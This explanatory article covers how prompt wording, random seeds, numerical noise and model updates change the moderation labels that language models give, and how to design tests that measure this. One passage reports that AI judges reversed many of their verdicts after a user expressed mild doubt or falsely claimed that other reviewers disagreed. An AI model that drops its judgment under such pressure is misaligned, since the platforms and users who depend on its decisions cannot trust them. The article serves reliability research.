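# Sensitivity of language-model moderation labels to prompt wording and random seed

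## How a language model produces a moderation label

Content moderation is the checking of posts, comments and messages against a platform's rules. Platforms and researchers now give part of this work to large language models, programs that generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The model receives the rules and a post, and returns a moderation label, which is a decision on that post such as "flag" or "do not flag". Rewording the same rules can change the label a post gets, and sometimes so can running the same request again. The way the model produces a label explains both effects and gives a fair idea of which posts' labels are likely to change.

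### From a policy to a label

These models are instruction-tuned, meaning that after a first round of training on general text, their developers train them further on instructions paired with suitable responses. The prompt is the text a user passes to the model. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) build each prompt from a statement of the task, the policy, and the content to judge. The task statement and policy together make up the instruction, which stays the same from post to post while the content changes.

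For example, the prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) begins by addressing the model as "an expert content moderator for a social media platform". The rest of the prompt contains the safety policy, an instruction to use only the labels defined in that policy, and the post.

Software first cuts this text into tokens, chunks that average about four characters in English. The model then computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. One token is added to the output and to the end of the text, and the cycle repeats.

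A language model classifies text by the same next-token prediction it uses to write an essay. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a prompt that ends where the next word should be "positive" or "negative"; the word with the higher probability is the answer. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, stress that the model has no internal table of classes to retrieve a label from. The prediction, and therefore the label, depends on the whole prompt.

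*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) turns each post into a question with two options, (A) for flag and (B) for do not flag, and reads the probabilities of the two letters where the verdict belongs in the answer. Other tokens also get a little probability there, so Hu rescales the two values to sum to one. A platform without access to the probabilities has to take the label from the generated text, usually with a small program that searches for the letter or a word like "flag".

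In the usual pipeline for older automatic moderators, policy staff write guidelines, human annotators label posts according to them, and engineers train a classifier on the labelled posts (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, *Policy-as-Prompt*, 2025). The classifier never receives the policy itself, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes in presenting two models that do. The classifier has to learn the rule from similarities among the posts that annotators marked unsafe.

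Such a classifier is slow to change because a new policy requires retraining, but it has no instructions to reword. With a prompted model, staff can change the policy in minutes by editing the prompt, but every word of that prompt is part of the input from which the model computes a label. Palla and colleagues add that a large labelled dataset contains enough repetition to smooth over isolated annotator mistakes, whereas a prompt has to convey the whole policy in one formulation.

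### The margin

Suppose the model answers with a single token, and only the tokens for flag and do not flag matter. The margin m is the logit for flag minus the logit for do not flag. Softmax over two options then reduces to a short formula for the chance of flagging:

P(flag) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T))

T is the temperature, a number by which the software divides all logits before applying softmax. At T = 1, the margin also equals log(P(flag) / P(do not flag)), which is the difference between the two log-probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels. Hu computes the margin this way, which is useful because many systems return log-probabilities but not raw logits.

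At T = 1, a borderline post with m = 0.4 has a 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or 0.60, chance of being flagged. If the model labels the post twice with independent random draws, the two labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance of flagging. Here that is 48%, close to the 50% for two flips of a fair coin. A post with m = 4 has a 0.98 chance of being flagged, and its two labels disagree only 3.5% of the time.

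Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be chosen. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin with four candidate tokens, the leading token has a probability of 0.44 at T = 1, 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 0.95 at T = 0.1. The two-option formula depends only on the ratio m/T, so the borderline post's label is exactly as stable at T = 0.1 as the clear post's label is at T = 1. The model's scores for the borderline post stay the same, but the lower-scoring option is less likely to be chosen.

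As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. People usually call this temperature 0, although the formula cannot divide by zero. The documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, defines a temperature of zero as greedy sampling and sets the default to 1, so a tester who leaves the setting alone gets random draws. Under greedy decoding, the label depends only on the sign of the margin. Both posts are labeled flag on every run, and the labels don't show that the two options were almost equally probable for one of them.

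If a rephrased instruction lowers both margins by 1, the first post's margin falls from 0.4 to −0.6 and its greedy label flips to do not flag. The second post's margin falls from 4 to 3, and its label stays the same. The equal shift is a simplification, since a real rewording may move one post a lot and another hardly at all, or in the opposite direction. In either case, a label flips under greedy decoding only if the shift is towards zero and larger than the margin's distance from zero. Barrie and colleagues similarly attribute flips to items near a decision boundary, where more than one label remains plausible.

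### Four sources of change

In the example, the new wording changed the margin, while the random draws changed only the output. A label can also change because of small numerical differences between runs that should be identical, or because the model itself has changed. A test can isolate the effect of one of these four factors only if it holds the other three constant.

Testers vary the wording of a prompt on purpose. A strict paraphrase rewords the instruction without changing the policy. "Flag posts that threaten a person with violence" and "If a post threatens violence against a person, flag it" ask for the same thing, so a difference in labels between them is a defect. "Flag posts that could come across as threatening" is a wider policy, so a different label may be correct.

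A content paraphrase rewords the post being moderated. If "I will break your legs" becomes "you should look after your legs", the meaning has changed, and a careful human moderator might also decide differently. Content paraphrases help test whether users can evade moderation by choosing milder words, but they provide little evidence about whether the operator's phrasing of the policy matters. Rewording the instruction also has a wider effect than rewording a single post, because the instruction goes into every prompt and can shift the margins of a whole platform's posts at once.

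When the temperature is above zero, the software uses random draws to choose the label. With two options, it is as if the software drew a number between 0 and 1 and returned "flag" if that number was below the probability of flagging. A draw of 0.37 would flag both the borderline post and the clear one, while a draw of 0.82 would flag only the clear one. The decoding seed is the number that starts the series of draws, so a run with the same seed and the same probabilities gives the same label. For the borderline post, a different seed might still give the other label. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the decoding seed has no effect.

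A training seed controls random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. It is different from a decoding seed, though papers may call both "the random seed". Changing the training seed means training again, which produces a model with different weights, whose margins may differ on every post. Someone who uses a finished model through a provider can often set the decoding seed but never the training seed. When a paper on a trained classifier gives results over five seeds, those results usually come from five separately trained models.

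A tester who runs each wording only once at T = 1 can easily confuse the effect of wording with random variation between draws. For the borderline post above, one draw under the old wording and one under the new disagree 53% of the time, but two draws under the old wording disagree 48% of the time. A single flip on such a post is therefore almost no evidence that the wording had an effect, even though here the new wording did reverse which label was more probable.

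Numerical differences are the least visible of the four. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most differences between nominally identical runs to servers that change this order depending on how many requests they process together. The margin then moves slightly even though the prompt and settings are the same. If it moves by 0.01, a one-token greedy label can flip only if the margin was within 0.01 of zero.

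OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says users can get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs by fixing the seed and keeping every other parameter the same. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that with a fixed seed, the model makes a best effort to repeat its output but doesn't guarantee it. By default, the service picks a random seed.

The last source of variation is a new model behind an existing name. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the name chat-latest, which points to whichever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses, got an updated model on 24 June 2026. Anyone who sent the same moderation prompt to that name in May and again in July was testing two models. Changes to the provider's configuration can have a similar effect, and OpenAI returns a code called system_fingerprint with each answer so that users can notice them. A changed code means that outputs may differ, but it does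 not identify why a particular label changed.

### Models that reason before they answer

Everything so far assumed that the label is the first thing the model generates. Many current models write a chain of reasoning, often hundreds of tokens long, before giving the label. The probabilities of "flag" and "do not flag" then depend on that reasoning as well as the prompt. The post has no single margin before the run starts, because each possible chain of reasoning leads to its own.

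Liu and colleagues write the overall chance of a label as an average over the possible chains, each weighted by its own probability:

P(label | prompt) = Σ P(label | reasoning, prompt) × P(reasoning | prompt)

The sum covers far too many chains to compute exactly, so it is estimated by sampling several chains and averaging the label probabilities at the end of each.

A made-up case shows why one run is not enough. Suppose 60% of the chains for a post conclude that it breaks the policy and end with a margin of +6, and the other 40% conclude the opposite and end with −6. In any single run, the model appears almost certain, since it assigns a probability above 0.99 to its label. Yet the overall chance of flagging is 0.60, and two runs disagree 48% of the time, just as for the borderline post with m = 0.4. The uncertainty now lies in which chain the model produces. Liu and colleagues likewise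 argue that reasoning models give extreme scores because the reasoning often already states the conclusion and the final token only repeats it.

Greedy decoding follows one chain of reasoning, choosing the most probable token at each step, and that chain can end in a label that most sampled chains would not reach. A reworded instruction or a rounding difference at an early token can also lead the model to a different chain and a different conclusion. So even with greedy decoding, a tiny disturbance can flip the label of a post whose final margin is not tiny. Sometimes the final probabilities are unavailable, as Hu found with GPT-5.4 mini, a reasoning model whose interface hides them. A tester must then run the prompt repeatedly and count the labels.

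### False alarms and misses

When a label flips between two runs, a tester needs a reference label for the post to tell which run was wrong. Reference labels normally come from people who applied the same policy. A run can flag a post that the policy allows or miss one that it prohibits, and each kind of error has its own rate.

| Reference label | Model flags | Model does not flag | Error rate |
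|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | False alarm | Correct | False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all benign posts |
| Harmful | Correct | Miss | Miss rate = misses ÷ all harmful posts |

The false-alarm rate is a share of the benign posts, while the miss rate is a share of the harmful ones, a difference people often overlook. If a model flags 20 of 100 benign posts and fails to flag 10 of 100 harmful ones, its false-alarm rate is 20% and its miss rate is 10%. Neither rate would change if the test had ten times as many benign posts and the model wrongly flagged the same share of them.

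Under greedy decoding, a rewording that lowers every margin, like the one in the two-post example, can only remove flags, so it cannot increase false alarms or reduce misses. When a rewording raises some margins and lowers others, the rates can stay the same even though individual labels change. For example, if a paraphrase clears five of the 20 wrongly flagged benign posts and causes the model to flag five other benign posts, the false-alarm rate is still 20%, but ten people have had the decision on their post reversed.

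## Choosing the posts, the answer format and the rewordings

Whether a test catches reversals like those ten depends on choices the tester makes before sending the first prompt. The tester chooses the posts first, because how consistent a model looks under the same two wordings can depend on which posts it labels. The answer format comes next and the paraphrases last, because nobody can tell whether a paraphrase changed a label until the software reads labels correctly.

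### Which posts to test

A balanced set contains about as many harmful posts as benign ones. Hu assembled one from seven public safety benchmarks, with about 200 items from each, because a model that flags everything would score well on a test made only of harmful items. With many posts of both kinds, a tester can see whether a new wording adds false alarms, adds misses, or reduces one while increasing the other.

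The overall flip rate on a balanced set is a poor guide to a platform, though, because harmful posts are usually rare there. Suppose a rewording flips 8% of harmful posts and 2% of benign ones. The overall flip rate is 5% on a balanced set, but on a platform where 2% of posts are harmful, it is 0.02 × 8% + 0.98 × 2%, or about 2.1%. A tester can reweight the results from any balanced set this way, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the test posts resemble the platform's own. Benchmark posts can be unusual. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested hate-speech classifiers on four datasets, including one of constructed test cases and one of texts that annotators wrote to fool classifiers.

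A random sample of real traffic can be used to estimate directly how many moderation decisions a new prompt would change. If 2.1% of labels flip and the platform handles a million posts a day, the new prompt changes about 21,000 decisions a day. But such a sample gives an imprecise estimate of the miss rate. If 2% of posts are harmful, 500 random posts include about ten harmful ones, and a single flip among them moves the miss rate by ten percentage points. Adding harmful posts from the moderation queue helps, but the queue holds only posts that a user or an earlier filter already flagged.

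Testing borderline posts is the quickest way to find flips. Meta's *Jagged Judges* (2026), which studied nine models as judges of harmful content and other material, deliberately sampled hard cases. The researchers took only items from WildGuard, a safety dataset, in which a model had complied with an adversarial prompt, because refusals and harmless requests are too easy to label. They then repeated the experiment on 100 unfiltered items. After the user expressed mild doubt, the models changed 28.0% of their verdicts on the hard items and 19.6% on the unfiltered ones. For the other scripted challenges, the gap between hard and unfiltered items was about 5 to 13 points.

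Those flips followed an objection from the user, not a reworded instruction, and the comparison covers only one dataset. The direction of the bias is clear, but its size in a paraphrase test is unknown. A set of borderline posts gives good evidence that flips occur and helps a tester find the wordings that cause most of them, but its flip rate should not be the headline figure.

Testers can pick borderline posts by their margins, by disagreement among several models, or by disagreement among human annotators. Posts picked by the margins of the model under test are hard for that model in particular, so they make an unfair set for comparing it with other models.

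Public benchmarks often err the other way, by leaving out borderline posts. Hu dropped items with the middle toxicity score from one benchmark, and Paschalides and colleagues kept comments from one dataset only where a strict majority of annotators agreed. Both steps make the reference labels more trustworthy, but they probably remove many of the posts whose labels are most likely to flip. In *Jagged Judges*, a made-up claim of disagreement from other reviewers changed 37.0% of binary verdicts on WildGuard items where the human annotators had split, and 26.6% where they had been unanimous.

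Hu found that 100 items per benchmark gave the same ranking of five models as the full set, and the same main direction of error for each model. Measuring a flip rate takes more posts, since a 2% rate in 100 posts is only two flips. Near copies reduce the effective sample size, because 200 posts built from 20 templates may carry little more information than 20 posts. Paschalides and colleagues linked texts that differed only in letter case, spacing or character encoding, and a tester can use the same routine to remove duplicates.

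### The answer format

The answer format can affect the label, so the tester should use the same format for every wording. A single token such as A or B takes little compute to generate and gives the margin directly. JSON, a text format with named fields, has room for a reason or a confidence score and is easy for software to read. Free text suits models that reason before answering but is the hardest to turn into labels.

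*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for a score from 0 to 2 and may write "two" or "this conversation scores a 2". Each variant needs its own parsing rule. The guide recommends structured output, a setting that forces the answer into a format the user specifies. Hu asked for JSON verdicts and could parse all but 2 of the 8,388 outputs.

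The order of the fields matters too. If a "reason" field comes before the "label" field, the label depends on the reasoning the model has already written. Putting the label first makes it a direct answer.

Evidence on whether the format changes decisions is mixed. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) measured how far an emotional narrative shifted the decisions of eight models, though on approve-or-deny decisions rather than moderation. The shift was −0.8% in free text and −0.5% in JSON, a negligible difference. *Lost in Space* (2025) reports substantial differences in annotation results between output formats that look the same to a person. Models usually put a space or a new line before an answer, and "flag" with a leading space is a different token from "flag" without one. One cause of the differences is that a format that forbids the space can push the model onto a token it has rarely used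 in that position.

The two results are compatible, because an average effect can stay the same while individual labels change in both directions. A sensible precaution is to rerun a subset of the posts in a second format and count how many labels change.

The order of the options also has to stay fixed, because if the wording and the order change together, nobody can tell which one caused a flip. Swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" is a useful test of whether an option's position affects the model's answer, but it belongs in a separate run, as in Hu's design.

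Each call should contain one post. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, sent Claude Sonnet 5 up to 50 texts at a time. Batching greatly reduces the number of calls, but a post's label may then change depending on which other posts are in the input.

### How a parsing fault passes for a flip

Suppose the first wording ends with "Answer FLAG or ALLOW", and the parser records "flag" if the answer contains the word "flag" and "do not flag" otherwise. For a harmless post, the model answers "ALLOW" under the first wording and "I would not flag this post" under the second. The parser records the second answer as "flag" because it contains that word, so the results show a flip even though the model made the same decision both times.

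Refusals cause the opposite error. "I can't help with this content" doesn't contain the word "flag", so the parser records "do not flag" for what may be one of the worst posts in the set. If a rewording makes the model refuse 4% of the harmful posts, all of which it used to flag, the miss rate rises by four points, just as it would if the model had become more lenient.

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), Llama 2 13B often added long explanations that contained both permitted answers, "good" and "bad", while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave many unparseable answers because it refused on ethical grounds. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), 9.2% and 10.2% of the outputs from the two smallest Llama models fit no label on an explicit hate-speech task. The share was zero or close to zero for the other 16 models.

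These rates can change with the prompt, which makes them a risk in a flip test. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) sorts answers under greedy decoding into valid answers, indeterminate answers such as "Potentially", and failures (refusals or answers that ran past the length limit). Across five prompt styles, Gemma 12B gave no valid label for 15.34% of posts. One style cut Llama 8B's refusals to 0.07%. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, hit the limit of 2,048 tokens mainly when the prompt included a definition with contemporary examples.

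The strongest evidence that such faults can inflate a whole result comes from general question answering. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models with 12 prompt templates under greedy decoding. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates when they scored it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, but only 0.005 when a second language model scored its written answers. The templates also changed how the answer was requested, for example with numbers instead of letters, and rigid scoring handles unexpected answer formats badly.

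Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring, but their human check supports a weaker claim. People read Gemma-2's answers to 50 ARC-Challenge questions under all 12 templates, and for 14% of the questions the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. Average accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses cancelled out. In a moderation test, a 14% flip rate would be serious because each flip changes the decision about somebody's post.

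The tester should therefore save every raw answer and read those behind the flips, or a good sample of them, before trusting the number. Invalid answers need their own category. Mamaev and colleagues treated failed requests as missing data and never gave them a label. They allowed "indeterminate" as an answer for texts that lacked the information a definition required.

Leaving out the missing cases without saying so is also a mistake, since refused posts are unlikely to be typical. For example, if 40 of 1,000 posts have no valid label under at least one of two wordings, and 30 of the other 960 flip, a study should report both counts. The flip rate is 3.1% among posts with two valid labels, and between 3.0% and 7.0% over all 1,000 posts, depending on what the 40 labels would have been. A platform that sends refusals to human reviewers can count "review" as a third outcome, which fills in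 the missing labels.

### Which rewordings keep the policy

Some kinds of change are nearly always safe, and others change the policy however small they look.

| Kind of change | Example | Same policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "post" becomes "message" | Usually; "attack" to "offend" is stricter |
| Formality | "don't flag" becomes "do not flag" | Yes |
| Sentence structure | "Flag it if…" becomes "If…, flag it" | Yes, if each exception stays with its rule |
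| Punctuation | A full stop becomes a colon | Yes, except where a comma decides what a condition covers |
| Layout | A list in a sentence becomes bullet points | Yes |
| Added definition | "Hate speech means…" | No |
| Added example | "…such as slurs" | No |
| Moved threshold | "When in doubt, flag" | No |

The test should include changes to punctuation and single words, even though they look trivial. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) ran 16 open models on large sets of reworded instructions for simple language tasks, such as writing a word that lacks a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of one model, Flan-T5-large, by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. These models are old and small and the tasks aren't moderation, so the figures aren't a guide to moderation with current models. But the same edit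 can help one model and hurt another, so a tester can't reuse a list of "safe" wordings from a different model.

A model that follows its instructions ought to change some labels when it receives more of them, so adding a definition is more than a paraphrase, though testers sometimes count it as one. Paschalides and colleagues gave models each dataset's own definition of hate speech, along with descriptions of the labels, and this changed up to 28% of a model's predictions. Agreement with the human labels improved significantly in 29% of the comparisons and worsened in as many. An added clause can also affect one type of post in particular. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), telling models that hate speech can take the form of coded language, irony or sarcasm improved their results on implicit hate.

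The clearest case of prompts that should produce different labels is a pair with different thresholds for removal. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) includes two moderation prompts for hate speech. Under one, the model removes only content that explicitly dehumanises people and allows slurs used without that intent. Under the other, it removes anything that someone could consider disrespectful, with the added instruction "When in doubt, remove." Each is a reasonable policy for some platform, and a crude joke should get different labels under the two.

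Here is a short instruction to work with: "Flag the post if it attacks people because of their race, religion or sexual orientation. Otherwise, do not flag it." These three rewordings keep the policy:

1. "If the post attacks people because of their race, religion or sexual orientation, flag it. If it does not, do not flag it." Only the order of the clauses has changed.
2. The original text with race, religion and sexual orientation on separate lines as bullet points. This changes the layout and no words.
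3. "Kindly flag the post if it attacks people on the grounds of their race, religion or sexual orientation. In all other cases, do not flag it." The register is more formal, but the forbidden act, the required motive and the three characteristics are the same.

And these two do not:

4. "Flag the post if it attacks racial, religious or sexual minorities. Otherwise, do not flag it." This reads like a tidier version of the original. But a post that calls white people vermin breaks the original rule in any country, and in a country where they are the majority it doesn't break this one. A post that abuses a Muslim neighbour over a parking space may break the new rule and not the original, because the words "because of" have gone. The difference is a real one between policies: among the datasets that Paschalides and colleagues used, one excludes attacks on people solely for being white, male or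 heterosexual.
5. "Flag the post if it could offend people because of their race, religion or sexual orientation. Otherwise, do not flag it." A mild joke about Catholic guilt attacks nobody and could offend somebody.

Both faults can be found by looking for a post that should get different labels under the two wordings. If someone who knows the policy can find one, the rewording changes the policy. That person should make this judgement before seeing any model output, because afterwards it is tempting to discard the paraphrases that produced flips. Mamaev and colleagues guarded against this by freezing their prompts and publishing hashes, short codes that would reveal any later edit.

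Policy changes are still useful as a baseline for judging the effect of rewording. Mamaev and colleagues had three models label the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts, including hate speech, and under paraphrases of a single definition. On average, swapping the definition changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as paraphrasing it. If a model's labels changed as often under a paraphrase as under a new policy, the model would be poorly suited to applying either policy.

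### How researchers have checked paraphrases

Most testers get their paraphrases from a language model, and some of those paraphrases will be wrong. Mizrahi and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate about 5,000 reworded instructions for two benchmarks, and an annotator checked every one. The reworded instructions were correct 90% of the time on LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, and 84% of the time on BIG-bench Hard, a harder collection. On LMENTRY, the share ranged from 79% to 96% depending on how the paraphrases were generated.

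They also found that removing the bad paraphrases hardly changed how the models ranked, and suggested that manual checking may be unnecessary. That doesn't carry over to a flip test, because a ranking averages over about 200 paraphrases per task, so a few bad ones have little effect, whereas a post counts as flipped as soon as one wording changes its label. If 84% of paraphrases are correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten in a set are correct is 0.84^10, or about 17%. Someone therefore has to read the paraphrases, which takes less than an hour for ten paraphrases of a short policy.

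*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used a different rule to check meaning, accepting an edit if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes no information needed to reach it. A language model judged samples of every type of edit, three experts labelled samples of the riskiest types, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. The rule works for a science question, whose correct answer stays the same however it is phrased, but in moderation the correct answer depends on the instruction itself. The fourth rewording above would pass this check on any test set that happens to contain no attacks on a majority group.

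People don't always agree on what counts as equivalent either. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) built AUGMENT, a framework that generates five kinds of paraphrase: changed prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, formal style, and African American English. Each paraphrase has to make the requested kind of change, keep the meaning, and sound natural. Two annotators agreed well on prepositions and formal style, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.75 and 0.92. For synonyms, kappa was only 0.16 to 0.23, and many of the disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural. Automatic filters did no better on synonyms, and human annotators rejected about a third of the synonym paraphrases that the filters accepted.

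Averages can hide opposite effects of rewording. Chataigner and colleagues tested nine models on general-knowledge questions and on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BBQ over all the controlled paraphrases differed from its accuracy on the original wording by only 0.12% in relative terms, but it rose 1.92% when the paraphrases used a formal style and fell 1.6% when they used synonyms. For Gemma3-12B, changing the voice cut accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation.

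AUGMENT rewords the background text or the question but not the instruction. In moderation, that corresponds to paraphrasing the content being moderated, so the effect sizes may not carry over to rewordings of the instruction. A tester should still record the kind of each paraphrase and write at least two of each kind, because with only one, an effect of formality looks the same as a quirk of that particular sentence.

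### A random string in place of a paraphrase

*Jagged Judges* raises an objection to the whole approach. When a model enforces a specific policy, the exact wording can legitimately decide whether content breaks it. Two phrasings that are equivalent for a quiz question may therefore not be equivalent for enforcement, and a label that changes between them might be correct.

Instead, the researchers leave the policy unchanged and append 64 random letters and digits to the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions. They wrap the string in a tag instructing the model to ignore it. They run each item ten times, with a new string each time, at temperature 0 where the model allows it. They call this "seed injection", although the string is part of the input and is unrelated to the decoding seed. Because the string has no meaning, no interpretation of the policy can justify a change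 in label between trials.

This test isolates the effect of the random string once we subtract the label changes that occur when an identical prompt is repeated, as they did for all nine models. But operators don't add random strings to their policies. They replace "attack" with "abuse", or turn a paragraph into a list, and a model whose labels don't change when the string is added may still react to those edits.

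Results from Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's sensitivity to stray characters can differ from its sensitivity to paraphrasing. They padded multiple-choice questions with stray characters, which is fairly close to adding a random string, and separately paraphrased them. The worst padding lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 1.9 points, and the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, the drops were 0.8 points for padding and 5.7 for paraphrasing. Anyone who had tested only padding would have wrongly concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than GPT-5.

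The objection is strongest for synonyms and very weak for line breaks. A careful tester can run both tests and interpret the results differently. Flips under the random string, beyond those that occur when the same prompt is repeated, can be counted as defects without further argument. An operator can use flips under checked paraphrases to learn what to expect when staff edit the prompt, but a person has to read the post behind each disputed flip and decide whether the two wordings mean the same thing for that post.

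### Running every wording with every seed

Once the posts, format and wordings are settled, the experimenter still has to choose which combinations to run. Running each wording once requires the fewest runs, but it cannot separate the effect of wording from chance variation. Romanou and colleagues did this, so they treat their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

A crossed design runs every wording with every decoding seed on the same posts, using at least two seeds. Comparing runs that share a wording but differ in seed measures the random variation, and comparing runs with different wordings shows how much variation the wording adds.

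Comparing wordings only under the same seed can understate the effect of rewording. Both wordings may receive the same random draw, and their labels then differ only if that draw falls between the two probabilities of flagging. For the borderline post whose chance of being flagged fell from 0.60 to 0.35 when the instruction changed, the two wordings disagree about 25% of the time with a shared draw, while two seeds under the old wording disagree 48% of the time. A tester who subtracted the seed disagreement from the wording disagreement would get a negative estimate for the effect of rewording. Comparing different wordings under different seeds avoids this problem, and the crossed design already includes those pairs.

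Under greedy decoding, repeated runs of the same prompt replace runs with different seeds. Mamaev and colleagues did something similar for Claude Sonnet 5, which they ran without control over the temperature. They sent the same prompt again and used the term "repeat floor" for the share of labels that changed. In either case, the calls should go out in random order. If all the runs of one wording happen on Monday and those of another on Thursday, a model update in between will look like an effect of wording.

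The number of calls is posts × wordings × seeds. With 500 posts, an original instruction plus five paraphrases, and five seeds, that is 500 × 6 × 5 = 15,000 calls. Repeating them with the option order swapped doubles the total to 30,000. Reasoning models cost more because they generate a lot of text before the label.

The tester can reduce the number of calls in two ways. If the model answers with a single token and the provider returns log-probabilities, one call per post and wording gives the probability of flagging directly, so 3,000 calls replace 15,000. Otherwise, the tester can keep all five seeds for a borderline set of 100 posts (3,000 calls) and use two seeds for the 500 posts from traffic (another 6,000).

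## What rewording the instruction does to the labels

The tests so far are smaller than that crossed design. Most report a score for each wording but not the label of each post, so readers have to work out from the scores how many labels must have changed.

### Equal accuracy, different labels

Palla and colleagues worked with moderators from a large music platform to label 2,115 users' playlist requests. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then assigned each request to a category such as hate, self-harm, jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its rules) or not violating. The researchers restricted the model's output to the permitted categories.

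The experiment used six versions of the same policy and ran each five times. The versions were the original text, one with altered punctuation, a structured one with bullet points, a concise one, a verbose one, and one in plain language for human annotators. The structured version scored highest and the verbose version lowest. The altered-punctuation and concise versions had average accuracies of 0.7890 and 0.7897. That difference amounts to one or two correct labels in 2,115 requests and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.631).

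These two wordings had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracies differed within individual categories, so they must have mislabeled different requests. Palla and colleagues use the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where two equally accurate models or prompts give conflicting labels to the same items.

Two wordings can be equally accurate and still produce different labels for many requests. The model mislabels about 21% of the requests under each wording, so the labels could differ on anywhere from almost none of the requests, if the mistakes are the same, to 42% of them (about 890), if the mistakes never overlap. Category scores narrow this range only a little, because gains and losses can also cancel out within a category. Palla and colleagues don't report how many requests changed label.

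Scores for "not violating" and self-harm stayed high under every style, but scores for jailbreak, harm and illegal goods varied a lot. An average over all categories would hide this difference from a platform that cares most about one category.

Some of the six styles are also closer paraphrases than others. The original hate policy covers prompts that "incite violence or hatred", while the verbose version sets a lower threshold by covering prompts that "have the potential to incite or provoke" such acts. A request for nationalist marching songs might have that potential without inciting anybody. Some of the verbose version's errors could therefore be cases where the model correctly applied the wider policy but was scored against labels based on the narrower one. The concise version stays closer to the original, and the punctuated version only drops or misplaces commas ("veteran, status"),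 so comparing those two is more informative.

Accuracy also varied when Palla and colleagues formatted the policy as plain text, XML, YAML or JSON (the last three mark up text for software). Someone who moves a policy from a document into a configuration file should therefore test it again, even if the wording is the same.

### One paraphrase, four small models

Hu reports false alarms and misses separately, which allows a much better estimate of how many labels flip. Hu tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model labelled about 200 items from each of three benchmarks under greedy decoding. XSTest pairs harmful prompts with benign ones that look dangerous, Ethics contains short descriptions of moral and immoral actions, and WildGuard includes adversarial prompts.

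Each model ran with the original instruction, a paraphrase of it, and a label-order swap, which is the original instruction with the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" exchanged. The table gives the false-alarm rate followed by the miss rate. The last column gives the fewest labels the paraphrase could have changed, given how much the two rates changed.

| Model | Benchmark | Original | Paraphrase | Letters swapped | Fewest labels changed by the paraphrase, of about 200 |
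|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest | 0.97 / 0.00 | 0.49 / 0.01 | 0.33 / 0.03 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ethics | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.93 / 0.03 | 0.42 / 0.17 | about 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildGuard | 0.68 / 0.21 | 0.45 / 0.24 | 0.36 / 0.12 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest | 0.21 / 0.00 | 0.24 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.03 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ethics | 0.12 / 0.47 | 0.12 / 0.51 | 0.20 / 0.25 | about 4 |
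| Qwen2.5-7B | WildGuard | 0.12 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.30 | 0.06 / 0.33 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | XSTest | 0.34 / 0.00 | 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.00 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Ethics | 0.26 / 0.06 | 0.30 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.46 | about 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | WildGuard | 0.25 / 0.12 | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.06 / 0.30 | 10 |
| OLMo-2-7B | XSTest | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.14 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Ethics | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.06 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 0.02 | about 30 |
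| OLMo-2-7B | WildGuard | 0.05 / 0.33 | 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.09 | 21 |

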